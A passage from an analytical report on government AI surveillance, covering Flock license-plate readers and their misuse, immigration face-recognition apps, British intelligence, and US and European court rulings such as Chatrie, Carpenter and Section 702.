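Another reply is that some data are hard to fake. A person can praise the government online while hating it, but can't easily hide their face at a protest or take a train without a ticket. So the data problem should affect opinion analysis more than movement tracking, and the studies that found surveillance effective are mostly about tracking. Language models make opinion analysis far cheaper than the Golden Shield's keyword searches did. Xu's theory implies that this should lead to more arrests, but the models also depend on the kind of evidence that frightened people distort. Which effect is larger is still unknown.

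Both sides may be right, because they are mostly talking about different tasks. The police need to find the organisers of the next protest, while the leadership needs to know why people are angry. Success at the first can make the second harder. Some scholars think reports of local protests help China's central government discover what local officials are hiding from it. If face recognition prevents a protest, the government never gets that information. A government in this position might remain in control for a long time while making worse and worse decisions, which would do little to reassure its citizens or researchers who worry about permanent dictatorship.

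Nor would inaccurate data do much to hinder a government that, as in Xinjiang, is willing to detain people for their religious habits.

### What carries over to states with courts and elections

In the export study, mature democracies did not import more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest, and the quality of elections did not decline in those that imported it during unrest. This is encouraging, but the study covers only international trade, so it would miss an American police department buying from an American company after a riot. The data also stop in 2021 and group weak democracies with autocracies, so they can't show how far a country's institutions have to decay before its government behaves differently.

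Xu's mechanism better explains what institutions do. To benefit from surveillance as Chinese counties did, officials have to identify their opponents, detain them for no real crime, and then neglect everyone else without losing office. Independent courts obstruct the detentions and competitive elections make the neglect risky, but neither automatically prevents the government from identifying people. A democracy could therefore build most of the system lawfully and see little of the harm until its courts or elections weakened.

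We can't judge from the Chinese estimates how likely that is, because they compare places within one authoritarian country, where every county lacked independent courts and competitive elections. It would be a mistake to conclude from them that a city with those institutions will have a quarter less protest, or a smaller welfare budget, if it buys face recognition.

Elections don't protect people from being identified and punished if officials have other ways to hurt them. Xu cites Venezuela, where in 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez, an elected president, obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It put the names into an easy-to-use computer program and distributed the program throughout the bureaucracy. Afterwards, voters on the list earned about 5 percent less and were less likely to have a job.

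## How democratic governments use AI to watch people

We know more about licence-plate readers in the United States than about almost any other AI surveillance in a democracy, because public records laws have forced police departments to release millions of their search logs. Much less is public about the tools American immigration agents use, and hardly anything about how British intelligence agencies use AI.

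### How Flock's network works

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, is the most prominent supplier of plate readers. Its more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities read 20 billion plates a month, according to a Washington Post investigation that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). That averages about 70 readings a month for each of the roughly 285 million vehicles registered in the United States, with far more for people who drive where cameras are dense. A camera leases for around $3,000 a year, or about 0.15 cents per reading.

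Each camera photographs the back of every passing vehicle. Image recognition software reads the plate and identifies the make, colour and details such as bumper stickers, and the system stores all this with the time and place. An officer with a login can look up a plate number without a warrant and see where cameras have recorded the car. Officers can also put a plate on a "hot list" to get an alert whenever a camera reads it. If they don't know the plate, they can search by description, such as any white minivan with bumper stickers. Schneier, in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a 2024 company presentation that also advertises searches for vehicles that seem to be travelling together, and notes that this kind of tracking is older than AI.

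Police departments own the data from their cameras and decide whom to share it with. Many share it across the country, so one search can cover thousands of local networks. Flock Safety argues that photographing a number plate doesn't invade anyone's privacy, because anyone on a public road can see it. Its *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) cites more than 30 court decisions supporting this argument and denies that the cameras track anyone, because each one only takes a picture at a single moment. That is true of one camera, but a searchable database of 70 readings a month can reveal a good deal about where someone goes. It is still unsettled whether the Constitution requires police to get a warrant to search it.

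Flock also sells video cameras that let officers search for people. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* suggests the search "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". Police have run at least hundreds of searches like this, some mentioning race or signs of political affiliation, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes another tool that monitors part of a city until someone who fits a description appears.

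The most ambitious tool, Flock's OS Investigate, is not yet in wide use. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* describes how WIRED reporters reconstructed it from code exposed through Flock's login pages. It can combine plate readings with arrest records, emergency calls and commercial identity databases. Fourteen of the ready-made prompts that WIRED examined need no plate, name or description. Instead, the officer enters a place, a period and a type of behaviour, and the software returns matching people or vehicles. One prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which would include many people running errands. Flock did not dispute these features, but said it is still developing the tool with a small group of police partners and may change it before a wider release.

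### Searches connected with protests

The digital rights group EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million Flock searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, including the "No Kings" marches of June and October 2025. Officers have to enter a reason for each search, and for these they often entered only "protest". Police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 camera networks for one Tennessee plate on the day of a rally about immigration policy, and gave the reason "protest veh". In Tempe, Arizona, police apparently searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period.

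Some of the searches were ordinary police work. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip that someone meant to harm protesters. The Border Patrol ran seven for a driver who had raised a middle finger at its vehicles and then allegedly forced one of them to brake hard. The driver later faced federal charges. EFF accepts that other searches may also relate to real crimes. The logs record what officers looked for but not what they did with the results, so we can't tell whether police punished anyone for protesting.

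More than 50 of about 3,900 agencies, or about 1.3 percent, ran protest searches. Flock replies that only 19 did, or 0.48 percent, but that is EFF's count for the No Kings marches alone. Flock would have a better case if it counted searches, because even 1,000 protest searches would be less than 0.01 percent of the 12 million. The actual number is uncertain because in about a fifth of the logs, or some 2.4 million searches, the officer gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation". Nobody outside the agency can check the purpose of those searches, which could include many more protest searches or hardly any.

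In a 2025 webinar, Flock taught police how they could monitor No Kings protests with its technology and their own databases, according to a 404 Media report quoted in beSpacific's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (2026). This training makes it harder to accept the company's description of protest searches as isolated incidents.

### Stalking and mistaken stops

The strongest evidence of abuse involves officers who spied for personal rather than political reasons. The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing license plate readers, 46 of them using Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, those women's new partners or women they wanted to meet. A police chief in Georgia looked up the plates of his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly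 600 times. A judge denied the ex-girlfriend a restraining order because she could not prove that the abuse was continuing. The Philadelphia Inquirer later reported that the Post had confirmed more than a dozen further cases.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, calls misuse inevitable and says the company's job is to help police catch it afterwards. Fifty officers is a tiny share of Flock's 140,000 active users, and police misused databases long before AI. City Journal cites an Associated Press count of more than 325 officers and employees who lost their jobs or were suspended for such misuse over three years. But a stalker with access to plate readers can see where his ex-girlfriend is driving, not just the address on her driver's licence record.

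*Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes changes that Flock announced in August 2026. By January 2027, officers will have to link every search to a case, and software will lock out users whose searches look abnormal. Both safeguards had been optional. Flock also cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. Robert Frommer, a lawyer who fights plate readers in court, called this "window dressing" because police will still decide whom to search, without a judge's approval. The ACLU of South Dakota objects that an exception for evidence could allow agencies to keep data on many innocent drivers indefinitely. *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in December Flock cut 28 percent of its staff and promised another safeguard without explaining how it would work.

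Police also harm people without meaning to. The Institute for Justice, the law firm where Frommer works, has documented at least 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers because of errors involving plate readers, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. Cameras misread the plate in only about a third of these cases, and in most of the others, officers had entered the wrong information or misunderstood what they saw. More accurate software would not have helped Chrisanna Elser of Bow Mar, Colorado, because the camera correctly recorded a truck like hers around the time a thief took a neighbour's package. An officer issued her a summons based on that record and declined to look at her dashcam footage, and she spent two weeks gathering evidence to clear her name.

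### What the cameras help to solve

Police have used Flock's cameras to find missing people, stop the abductor of a girl in Tennessee and search for the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. These cases are good evidence that the cameras can help, but they don't establish how often police would have failed without them.

Flock has claimed that its technology is instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. Its own employees did the study behind that claim, and one of the two academics who oversaw it later questioned the methods, according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

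A 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams provides much better evidence. They compared 216 agencies that installed cameras at different times with agencies that had none, and found that car theft fell by about 11 percent in the first year. They note in *City Journal* that other property crime did not fall as much, which makes a general decline in crime a less likely explanation. Flock Safety confirms in *Independent Study* (2026) that it supplied the installation dates, but says it did not fund the research or influence the findings.

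The study's other results are weaker. The share of car thefts that police solved by arrest rose by about 16 percent, but it had started rising before the cameras were recorded as active. Nationally, police solve about 8 percent of car thefts this way, so even if the cameras caused the whole increase, police would solve roughly one more case for every 75 thefts. Owners were no more likely to get a stolen car back, though those who did typically got it about six hours sooner. The study did not examine violent crime. Earlier evidence is even weaker. In Atlantic City, for example, shootings and car thefts fell after the city expanded its network, but another anti-crime programme had begun in the same month.

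To spot a stolen car, the system only has to compare each reading with a list of stolen plates, and it could then delete the readings that don't match. So the best evidence of a benefit is for car theft, which police could fight without keeping a long record of everyone's movements. Detectives do need stored data to trace a murder suspect's route, but there is no estimate of similar quality for how many murders they solve with it.

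The burden of surveillance is also uneven. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) found that a disproportionate share of licence plate readers in the Hampton Roads area of Virginia are in poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods.

### From car thieves to deportations

Langley built the first Flock camera in 2017 from an Android phone in a rainproof box, to protect a neighbourhood in Atlanta from a string of smash-and-grab thefts. Police departments then bought the cameras to find stolen cars and missing people, and Flock let them search one another's data. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) recounts that by May 2025, local officers were running nationwide searches for ICE, the deportation agency. The Border Patrol had its own access during a trial in the first half of that year. Flock says it has since paused that access, but EFF found that federal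 immigration agents had also got data through local officers who ran searches for them or lent them logins. Illinois forbids this kind of sharing, yet a state audit in 2025 found that ICE agents were getting Flock data.

A record of where a car has been is as useful for finding an immigrant as for finding a thief, so the cameras that collect it did not have to be redesigned for immigration enforcement. A council that approved cameras to fight car theft may never have debated their use for deportations, because local officers could run those searches with a few keystrokes.

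Flock now lets departments choose which types of offence outsiders can search their data for, so they can block immigration searches. This works only if officers state their purpose honestly. A Wisconsin officer accused of tracking his girlfriend had labelled his searches "welfare" checks, according to the criminal complaint.

### Data and face recognition in immigration enforcement

Federal immigration agencies also have powerful surveillance tools. In April 2025, the software company Palantir received $30 million to build a platform for ICE called ImmigrationOS, according to a list kept by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That September, ICE signed a contract with the face recognition company Clearview AI. Citing 404 Media, Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, describes another Palantir tool, ELITE, which displays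 possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Epstein adds that the government uses companies' software to combine public and non-public records with precise location data.

Epstein, who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, goes further and claims that software from Palantir and another contractor, Babel Street, flags criticism of the Trump administration as suspicious. Epstein also claims that their databases could be used to carry out a September 2025 presidential memorandum, which Epstein describes as ordering investigations of activists, civil society groups and donors. If that description is accurate, the memorandum is a reason to worry about political use of the databases, but it is not evidence that agents have used them that way.

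The evidence is firmer for Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph a person's face or fingers and compare the images with government records. Based on Department of Homeland Security (DHS) records, Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used it while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. A lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago alleges more than 100,000 uses, according to The Biggish. The privacy group EPIC (2025) cites an internal DHS privacy analysis, according to which people can't opt out and the government will keep their data for 15 years, even if they are citizens.

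DHS presents ICE and CBP's face-recognition app as a way to identify people, but beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* quotes WIRED's finding that the app does not verify anyone's identity. DHS ties the app's introduction to an executive order that called for a "total and efficient" crackdown on undocumented immigrants, but an executive order can't override constitutional limits on searches.

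The size of the database makes this worse. Suppose the software wrongly matches photos of two strangers once in 10 million comparisons. A search through all 1.2 billion images would still produce about 120 false matches. A genuine match would normally score higher than these, but if the person being searched for has no photo in the database, every match will be false.

The Biggish describes a case in which the app gave conflicting matches for a woman, and an agent testified to not knowing which was correct. Agents detained her anyway, partly because of the "possible match" and partly because she spoke Spanish and was with people they suspected of being noncitizens. Biometric Update mentions a US citizen whom ICE reportedly considered deportable because of a biometric match. A coalition led by EPIC says that ICE treats a match as definitive, while two other DHS agencies, including the one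 that developed the app, check identity documents when there is a problem with a match. ICE could presumably do the same.

DHS has also made a simpler version for local police, which tells them either to release the person or to contact ICE. Just Futures Law (2026) notes that it is unclear whether any police department uses this version, and that it is no longer in Google's app store.

### British intelligence agencies

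In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an inquiry into how British intelligence agencies use AI and which rules apply. It concludes that the agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the systems can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The cautious wording is justified, because the group had to infer all this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements.

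The best-established facts are about funding and computing. In July 2025, the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. In 2021, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was to host data for Britain's intelligence agencies, but we can learn little from a storage contract about what analysts do with the data.

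Intelligence agencies have described their use of AI only briefly. In 2024, the heads of MI6 and the CIA said their services used it to summarise material, generate ideas, find key information "in a sea of data" and test how well their own operations stay secret. These uses are plausible, but they are as consistent with monitoring ordinary people as with careful work on foreign spies.

Privacy International argues that the agencies use AI with few guardrails, since the government exempts them from many of its rules. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 still requires both a minister and a senior judge to approve a warrant for intercepting communications in bulk. But the Act predates modern language models, and it regulates the collection of data in more detail than the software that later interprets it. We found no wrongful identification or thwarted attack in the inquiry that we could trace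 to AI, though the agencies' secrecy means that either would probably remain unknown to the public.

### Who gets to check

Several of the most alarming accounts of AI surveillance describe what governments could do. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank-Harmon, 2026) opens with an invented protester whose pro-immigration bumper sticker triggers an alert. As in Ball's scenario, the technology is realistic, but its existence doesn't prove that any agency intends to use it that way. The lack of documented intent is not very reassuring, though, because the agencies hold the relevant records, and civil rights lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee have gone to court to get those about Mobile Fortify.

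The known cases are also a skewed sample, because reporters and lawyers look for abuse, and searches that find missing people rarely lead to lawsuits. Flock skews the picture the other way by publicising its successes. Routine audits could give a fairer idea of how common misuse is, but there have been few. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 Flock searches and flagged 85 of them, or 11 percent, though some of those turned out to be legitimate. In 2013, Minnesota's legislative auditor found that more than half of the 11,000 police users of an older database had made queries that suggested misuse.

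How well audits work also depends on who does them and what officers write down. Savannah's police department fired six employees after Flock's audit tool exposed misuse. In Milwaukee, however, prosecutors charged a detective with making 20 improper plate-reader searches, each logged as "test" or "training". The detective had investigated a colleague's searches. In one Missouri city, officers explained 85 percent of their searches with a single word and tied fewer than 3 percent to a criminal case. The FBI audits the agencies that use its databases and can cut off their access. Mourtgos and Adams want outside audits for plate readers too, but no equivalent system exists.

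## What constitutions and courts forbid, and what they leave open

A police officer can look up a license plate in Flock's network without permission from anyone outside the police. The US Constitution requires a warrant for many other intrusions. A judge may issue one only if there is "probable cause", meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the search precisely. But the police need a warrant only for a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, and most American legal disputes about surveillance are about what counts as one. The latest major ruling on this question, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), extends a line of reasoning that began almost sixty years earlier.

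### What counts as a search

Until the 1960s, courts generally counted something as a search only if officers physically intruded on a person's property. On that basis, the Supreme Court held in 1928 that tapping a phone line from outside a house was not a search. It abandoned that view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after FBI agents recorded the calls of a gambler named Katz with a microphone fixed to the outside of a public phone booth. Katz did not own the booth, but people who shut the door of a phone booth expect that nobody is listening. Since then, courts have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

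It isn't clear whose expectations count. If the test depends on what people actually expect, a government could shrink the Fourth Amendment just by announcing that it watches everyone. Opinion polls would also become legal evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch objects that judges are badly placed to measure public opinion and have no business enforcing their own views instead. The Supreme Court majority's answer to the problem is that a new technology should not take away privacy that people could reasonably count on before it existed.

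Two later rulings narrowed the protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it held the same for the phone numbers they dial. The justices reasoned that customers give this information to a company voluntarily and take the risk that the company will pass it on, a principle known as the third-party doctrine. The doctrine exposed a few kinds of business record in 1979, but companies now hold most people's messages, photos, searches and movements.

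In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. Taken literally, *Knotts* and the third-party doctrine would together leave nearly all the data used in AI surveillance unprotected, since that data consists of records held by companies and observations made in public. But the Court added that different principles might apply if police became able to track any citizen around the clock.

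They faced something close to that in *United States v. Jones* (2012), the case about 28 days of GPS tracking in which Alito wrote about practical protections. The Court ruled against the police because they had trespassed by attaching the tracker to the car. But five justices also agreed, in separate opinions, that tracking someone for that long is a search even if every trip is in public. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. A neighbour who sees you drive past a hospital learns almost nothing, while a month's record might show that you went there every Tuesday, stopped at a pharmacy afterwards and missed work the next day.

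*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied the same reasoning to records held by a company. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court ruled five to four that getting seven days or more of these records is a search. Chief Justice John Roberts declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the records reveal far more than a list of phone numbers does, and because nobody really chooses to share them. A phone creates them automatically, and modern life is hardly possible without one.

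Roberts called the decision narrow. The Court left two of the main remaining gaps by not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras and not considering the collection of data for national security.

### What *Chatrie* decided

In May 2019, a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security footage suggested that he had been using a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to search its records for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied an hour of anonymous location data for 19 users. The police picked nine of them, and Google sent two hours of data on their movements, including those outside the 150-metre radius. The police then picked three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

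On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion goes well beyond *Carpenter*. The government had argued that two hours of data reveal too little to matter. Kagan replied that two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist, a criminal defence lawyer or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the police find.

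This changes the mosaic theory. In *Jones* and *Carpenter*, the problem was that police collected a lot of data on one person. In *Chatrie*, they took only a little, but from a database that recorded each user's position about every two minutes, day and night. Kagan wrote that such a database gives the government "a virtual panopticon", however few hours it looks at. An agency therefore can't avoid the warrant requirement by making many small, precise queries, which is how AI software would search.

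The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, since Google users have to switch on the location feature. Kagan pointed out that Google prompts them repeatedly and warns Android users that their devices won't "work correctly" without it. She also rejected examining each app to see whether its users had a choice. Nearly everything people do on a phone involves agreeing to something, and in her view they don't give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

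A search is still lawful with a valid warrant, and the Court left the appeals court to decide whether this one was valid. The appeals court must examine whether the police had probable cause at each of the three steps and whether the warrant described each step precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the later steps failed, because officers chose whom to investigate further without asking a judge. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that it remains unknown whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant.

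The ruling probably won't help Chatrie. Under the good-faith exception, courts can admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turns out to be invalid, and the trial court admitted the location data on that basis.

### What the dissenters feared

Justice Samuel Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had helped create the mosaic theory, dissented. He argued that the majority had dropped every limit in *Carpenter* without offering a new one. He asked why police now need a warrant for a few minutes of phone location data but not for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, which can be just as revealing. Bank records can show which clinics someone visits and which churches they give money to, yet they remain unprotected under *Miller*. He warned that the warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance".

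Alito also thought that legislatures should take the lead on new technologies and that the case was a poor one for the Court to take. Google moved users' location histories from its servers to their phones in July 2025, so it can no longer answer requests like the one in this case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily given Google data about public movements.

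Gorsuch voted with the majority on different grounds. He would scrap the third-party doctrine, which he says "lets the government search almost whatever it wants whenever it wants", and ask instead whether the data belongs to the user. Google called the location history "your" information in its terms and let users edit or delete it, so he considered it Chatrie's property, like a diary left with a friend.

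Alito's complaint about missing limits is fair. Kagan compared location history to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users also regard as their own. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that this comparison was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind lower courts. For now, anyone worried about AI surveillance can read Alito's list as what the police may still obtain without a warrant.

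The next cases will most likely involve other searches that start without a suspect. In a reverse keyword search, police ask a company who searched for a particular phrase, such as a victim's address. Colorado's highest court said in 2023 that this required a warrant, and Pennsylvania's said in 2025 that it did not. Paul, Weiss expects similar disputes over requests to compare a photograph with a company's database of faces. The defence lawyers' association NACDL, which litigated *Chatrie*, has already advised its members on using the ruling to challenge other surveillance technologies.

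### One week of movements, obtained three ways

Suppose an agency wants to know where a nurse went last week. The nurse carries a phone, uses a weather app and drives to work, so the agency can find out in at least three ways. The law treats each differently.

| Method | What the agency gets | Does it need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records from the phone company | About 700 readings, each placing the phone within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles | Yes, apart from emergencies |
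| Buy the weather app's records from a data broker | Often satellite positions accurate to within metres, as frequent as the app recorded them | Agencies buy without one, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it |
| Search plate readers and street cameras | About 16 plate readings for an average American car, plus any footage that shows the nurse's face | Usually not, though courts may decide otherwise where coverage is dense |

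The number of phone readings comes from *Carpenter*, in which the suspect's phone produced 101 a day. The Constitution clearly protects the least precise of these records, but an agency can buy more precise ones.

Defenders of government data purchases argue that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and that buying from a willing seller is not a search. They point out that anyone else could buy the same records and that nobody has forced the company to hand them over. A 1986 law bars phone and internet companies from simply giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover data brokers, a gap critics call the "data broker loophole".

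Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* repeats an analogy from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology. If police without a warrant paid your landlord $100 for a spare key and walked in, nobody would call it constitutional. The analogy is imperfect because a landlord has no right to sell access to a tenant's home, whereas the small print of many apps permits the sale of data. But *Chatrie* makes that difference less important. If tapping "agree" does not count as truly sharing your movements with Google, it is hard to see why it should count as permission for a weather app to sell them to the FBI.

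Kagan's opinion leaves open whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data, although the case for requiring one is stronger than it was before June 2026. Near the start, she writes that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the data from a company, which would exclude purchases. But in her conclusion, she writes that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" the data, which would include them.

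Congress could settle the matter by statute but hasn't. In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for such purchases. The Senate never voted on it. In November 2026, EFF and more than 25 other groups were still asking Congress to close the loophole, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own agencies, but a state law can't stop a federal agency from buying Montanans' data.

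For cameras, the main question is whether *Knotts* still allows tracking confined to public places. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because phones, unlike cars, follow people into homes and doctors' offices. Police could use that distinction to defend plate readers and face recognition on the street. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, the courts are unlikely to draw the line there, because it would be illogical to protect people inside a church or an abortion clinic but not on the way to it.

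At least one appeals court has gone further than *Knotts*. In 2020, Baltimore police had planes photograph most of the city during daylight. Each person appeared as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house. In 2021, the court ruled by eight votes to seven that this was a search, even though the planes saw only what happened outdoors. A network of face-recognition cameras would be much better at identifying people than the planes were. But a city with 20 plate readers records far less than the planes did, and no court has said how many cameras make observation a search.

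### Section 702

The dispute over foreign intelligence is mostly about what happens to information after agencies collect it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Act's special court approves the programme as a whole for up to a year at a time, without a separate order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

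The agencies may not target Americans, but many Americans write to people who are targets, and the agencies keep both sides of the conversation. The FBI and other agencies can then search the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the FBI's count of these searches, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The last increase was 34 percent, though the intelligence director's office called it slight.

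The long-term fall suggests that internal rules can restrain an agency. But Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the real number could be much higher. She also objected that a 2024 law greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

Congress let Section 702 lapse, and it was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the surveillance continues because the court reportedly approved another year of it in March, and existing orders remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that they expire on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign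 power or its agent. It could hardly file hundreds of thousands of applications, so most of the programme would end.

Intelligence officials warn that this would cost lives. The government says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, relies on information from Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an attempt to renew the programme through the annual defence bill before January, when a Democratic majority that would probably reform it takes office. Supporters of the attempt include senior Democrats on the intelligence committees. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and believes he has never been so close to getting them, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In mid-November, negotiators had not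 decided whether to include the programme in the bill, and the question was still open in early December.

One bill from earlier in 2026 would simply extend Section 702. Another would require a warrant to search the collection for Americans' data and would narrow the list of companies that have to help. The administration could also bypass Congress. In June, two Republican committee chairs urged it to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records began under a similar presidential authorisation.

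Even the proposed warrant would protect only Americans. A person in Berlin who uses an American email service could still become a target, and no judge would have to approve searches of that person's messages.

### Analysing data the government already has

The government's defenders say that a search of Section 702 data needs no warrant because the government already holds the data lawfully. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the data to tax returns, which the FBI can get from the tax authority without a warrant in a fraud investigation. CSIS adds that the special surveillance court has held four times that searching the data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

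An ordinary federal court disagreed in February 2025. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, about a Brooklyn man convicted of trying to support terrorists, the judge became the first to apply the warrant requirement to these searches. As in *Chatrie*, the judge accepted that the government had acted in good faith, so the conviction stood. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the case was before an appeals court for the second time.

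CSIS's argument is weaker than it looks. In 2014, the Supreme Court ruled that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it, so lawful possession doesn't always include the right to search. Tax returns are also an awkward example, because federal law since the 1970s has generally required investigators to get a judge's order before using someone's tax return to investigate a nontax crime. Congress evidently thought the government should not be free to use everything it holds for every purpose.

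Outside such special cases, American constitutional law mostly regulates how the government obtains data and places few limits on how it analyzes that data. Once an agency has lawfully gathered license plate readings, purchased location data and public posts, no Supreme Court ruling requires it to get a warrant before using a language model to combine these records, guess at people's politics or rank people by risk. AI greatly reduces the work this analysis takes. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. A promise to use such models only lawfully would still allow much of this surveillance.

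### Europe asks whether surveillance is necessary

European judges spend much less time on whether something counts as a search. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and courts readily accept that storing or analysing information about people interferes with it. They then ask whether a sufficiently clear law allows the interference and whether it is "necessary in a democratic society", which means, among other things, that it must be proportionate to its purpose. All three ways of tracking the nurse, including the purchase, would normally have to pass this test.

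Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to data analysis in February 2023. The state of Hesse let its police use a Palantir platform to search across their own databases, and Hamburg had passed a similar law but not yet used it. Although the police already held the data lawfully, the judges ruled that automated analysis is a separate intrusion, because linking records can reveal things that no single record shows.

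According to the ruling, the severity of the intrusion depends on the data and the method. Looking up one suspect in a few databases is fairly minor, while letting software search for suspicious patterns among everyone in the files, including witnesses and victims, is severe. Self-learning systems raise particular concerns because people may be unable to check how such systems reach their results. Police may use the most intrusive methods only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when facts point to an identifiable danger. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they allowed almost unlimited analysis to prevent future crimes. A routine search like the Flock prompt that flags anyone who visits three shops in three days would be very hard to justify under these rules.

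The court struck down Hamburg's law but gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to fix its own. Hesse rewrote the law, and its police kept using the platform.

The proportionality test can also be lenient. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in England heard the case of a man whose face the South Wales Police may have scanned while he was shopping in Cardiff and later at a protest. The system compared every passing face with a watchlist and deleted the data almost immediately if there was no match. The judges ruled against the police because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and because the force had done too little to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

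But the court did not consider the scanning disproportionate. The judges reasoned that the negligible effect on Bridges did not become weightier because the cameras affected many other people in the same way. This reasoning misses the distinctive power of mass surveillance, since recognising everyone in a crowd gives a government power over the whole crowd that recognising a single passer-by would not, even if each person barely notices. The South Wales Police revised their policy and later resumed using the technology.

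The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online, apparently identified Glukhin with face recognition, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. The European court unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. It ruled that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law.

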